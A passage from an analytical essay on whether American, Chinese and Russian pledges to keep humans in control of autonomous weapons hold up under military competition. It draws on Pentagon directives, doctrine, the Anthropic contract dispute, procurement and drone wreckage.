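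The revision tightened some rules and loosened others. Human Rights Watch welcomed some new design limits and review requirements but objected that officials could still waive certain reviews. Breaking Defense reported a new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, if an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. The Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying the process.

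In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That deadline fell in early September. Reports since then on the Pentagon's new drone command don't mention a revised directive, so the 2023 text may still be in force. Tan argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning and that the definitions need an update.

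Other American documents have moved towards more autonomy. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to adopt AI much faster and to write contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a company's models. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report based on the document, says the doctrine describes current practice as "a human initiates actions" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The report adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

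The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Its chapter on the future is a forecast, not an order to build anything, so it is compatible with the Pentagon's statement. But the trend it forecasts runs counter to the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, which Bessent announced seven months later. The document is unclassified, so Washington could give it to Beijing in a doctrine exchange, though its contents would hardly reassure the Chinese.

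The strongest public challenge to Pentagon policy came from Anthropic, an American company whose models the armed forces were already using on classified networks. It refused to drop its terms limiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

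Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though the company didn't object to such weapons in principle. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful uses to allow. That is a reasonable position for an elected government, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But it also means that the Pentagon was unwilling to accept a contractual limit that it said it already observed. A contract would have been easier to enforce than a pledge to China, because a supplier may see how its customers use a model and an American court can order either side to comply.

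Hegseth's announcement of the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September was more of a plan than the creation some headlines reported. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to consult Congress by the end of the year, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and bring the command to an initial working state by 1 October 2027. If Congress passes no law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

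Hegseth said the command was needed because of the pace of war and pointed to Ukraine, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to develop weapons together in short cycles and to test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. That could improve testing, since a drone that works on a range may fail against real jamming. But it also brings weapons into use before anyone knows much about their errors, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier American promise, in the Political Declaration, to test rigorously.

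The November memo came eleven days after the Shenzhen summit. The mission it approves, as Vincent quotes it, is about building uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply and doesn't mention human control. The memo is a one-page timetable, so human control may be more likely to appear in the guidance for the armed forces that it required by 4 December. If that guidance defined a "major" action and required an officer to approve one, and the files showed that the wording came from the summit, there would be strong evidence linking the guidance to a dialogue. Senators could also ask the nominated commander at the confirmation hearing what instructions followed from Shenzhen.

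### China

China publishes much less about its armed forces, so it is harder to judge what they do and what has caused any change. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". CNAS notes that Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. The scholars were describing a possible future, which some of them presumably fear as much as their American counterparts do, but armies that expect such a future tend to prepare for it.

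Procurement suggests that China is preparing to use AI in its military. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the armed forces had sought robot dogs that could scout in packs, and that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that drives itself with the help of DeepSeek, a Chinese commercial model. A parade in Beijing that September featured uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and underwater drones. None of this shows that China has fielded weapons that choose their own targets. A robot dog may only carry a camera, and observers at a parade can't see how the equipment is configured.

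China's white paper on arms control appeared in November 2025, a year after the Lima meeting, and calls for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. The talks with the Americans can't have created this policy, because China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had already made human control a condition of acceptable weapons. The Geneva talks may have prompted Beijing to write the policy down, since governments write working papers for meetings.

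China also has a domestic reason to keep people in charge of military decisions. The Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and it may be as reluctant to delegate important decisions to software as to junior officers. That reluctance would lead to cautious rules for nuclear weapons and large operations regardless of what Xi told Biden or Trump. It might not limit the use of a drone to attack a single vehicle, because such an attack doesn't threaten the Party's authority.

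Procurement tenders would be better evidence of change than white papers because armed forces write tenders for suppliers, not for foreign readers. Suppose Chinese tenders for loitering drones started requiring a recall link and a recorded approval for each strike in 2027. If earlier tenders had rarely required these, and the new wording matched something Chinese and American officials had discussed, the talks would be a plausible cause. But a training accident could lead to the same requirements, so the timing alone wouldn't show that the talks caused them.

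### Russia

In Russia's case, the best evidence comes from wreckage, such as the V2U drones in which Ukrainian analysts found no radio. The analysts are in effect doing the inspections that no treaty provides for. They can examine any drone they recover without Russia's consent or advance notice to it, but only after the weapon has been used.

Russia's military appears from the outside to have moved towards autonomy while Russian diplomats have attended the Geneva talks. Russia also set up a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in late 2025. Jamming is enough to explain why the drones lack radios, since a drone that doesn't need a radio link can't be disabled by losing one. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so each side has strong reasons to jam the other's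 drones and make its own immune to jamming.

There is no sign that dialogue has restrained any Russian weapon. If Russia added radios to new V2U drones, Ukrainian analysts would find them, but would still have to work out whether the radios were meant to let an operator call off an attack or just to send back video, which commanders want anyway. Orders telling crews to cancel doubtful strikes, if captured with the drones, would be much better evidence of restraint.

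### Can an unchecked pledge survive competition?

Supporters of unverified pledges argue that they change a military's own practices. As CNAS points out, officials can quote a minister's promise when they ask for more tests or a longer review. Lawyers put the promise into manuals, colleges teach the manuals, and officers who have spent ten years asking for approval before a strike may go on asking. Directive 3000.09, for example, has survived three changes of president although no foreign power verifies it, and its review is demanding enough to influence what engineers propose.

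Armies have also kept some promises that nobody inspects. Most have observed the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, although it has no verification system. Fear of retaliation has often mattered more than law. In the Second World War, for example, Germany did not use poison gas in battle against enemies that could retaliate with gas.

But fear of retaliation only restrains a country if its enemy would notice the violation. A gas attack is hard to miss, while a drone strike leaves the same crater whether or not a person approved it. Because violations are so hard to detect, each side may assume that the other has already broken its promise. CNAS describes how this suspicion could lead both sides to cut back on testing so as not to fall behind.

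Competition also gives an army at war a more direct reason to drop the rule. Suppose 60 drones reach a battlefield together and five operators need ten seconds to approve each strike. The last drone waits two minutes, and the enemy can shoot it down in that time. An army whose drones don't wait will hit more targets and lose fewer drones. Submarine crews faced a similar choice in the First World War. The old rules required them to surface and let a merchant ship's crew escape before sinking it, but surfacing exposed the submarine to attack. Germany eventually sank ships without warning.

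The Pentagon's targeting doctrine already cites adversaries' advances as a possible reason for full autonomy. A Chinese planner who reads it could conclude that American advances might justify full autonomy for China too.

The competition argument seems stronger for drones and other battlefield weapons. Most of the documented changes in American and Russian practice since 2023 have been towards more autonomy, even as the pledges accumulated. The pledges may have slowed this shift, but that would be very hard to see from outside. The argument is much weaker for the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a government gains little from letting software make that decision and risks the destruction of its country. A promise to keep humans in control of it is likely to hold in peacetime, with or without inspectors. The greater danger is that a government might abandon the promise within hours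 if it thought it was about to lose its leaders.
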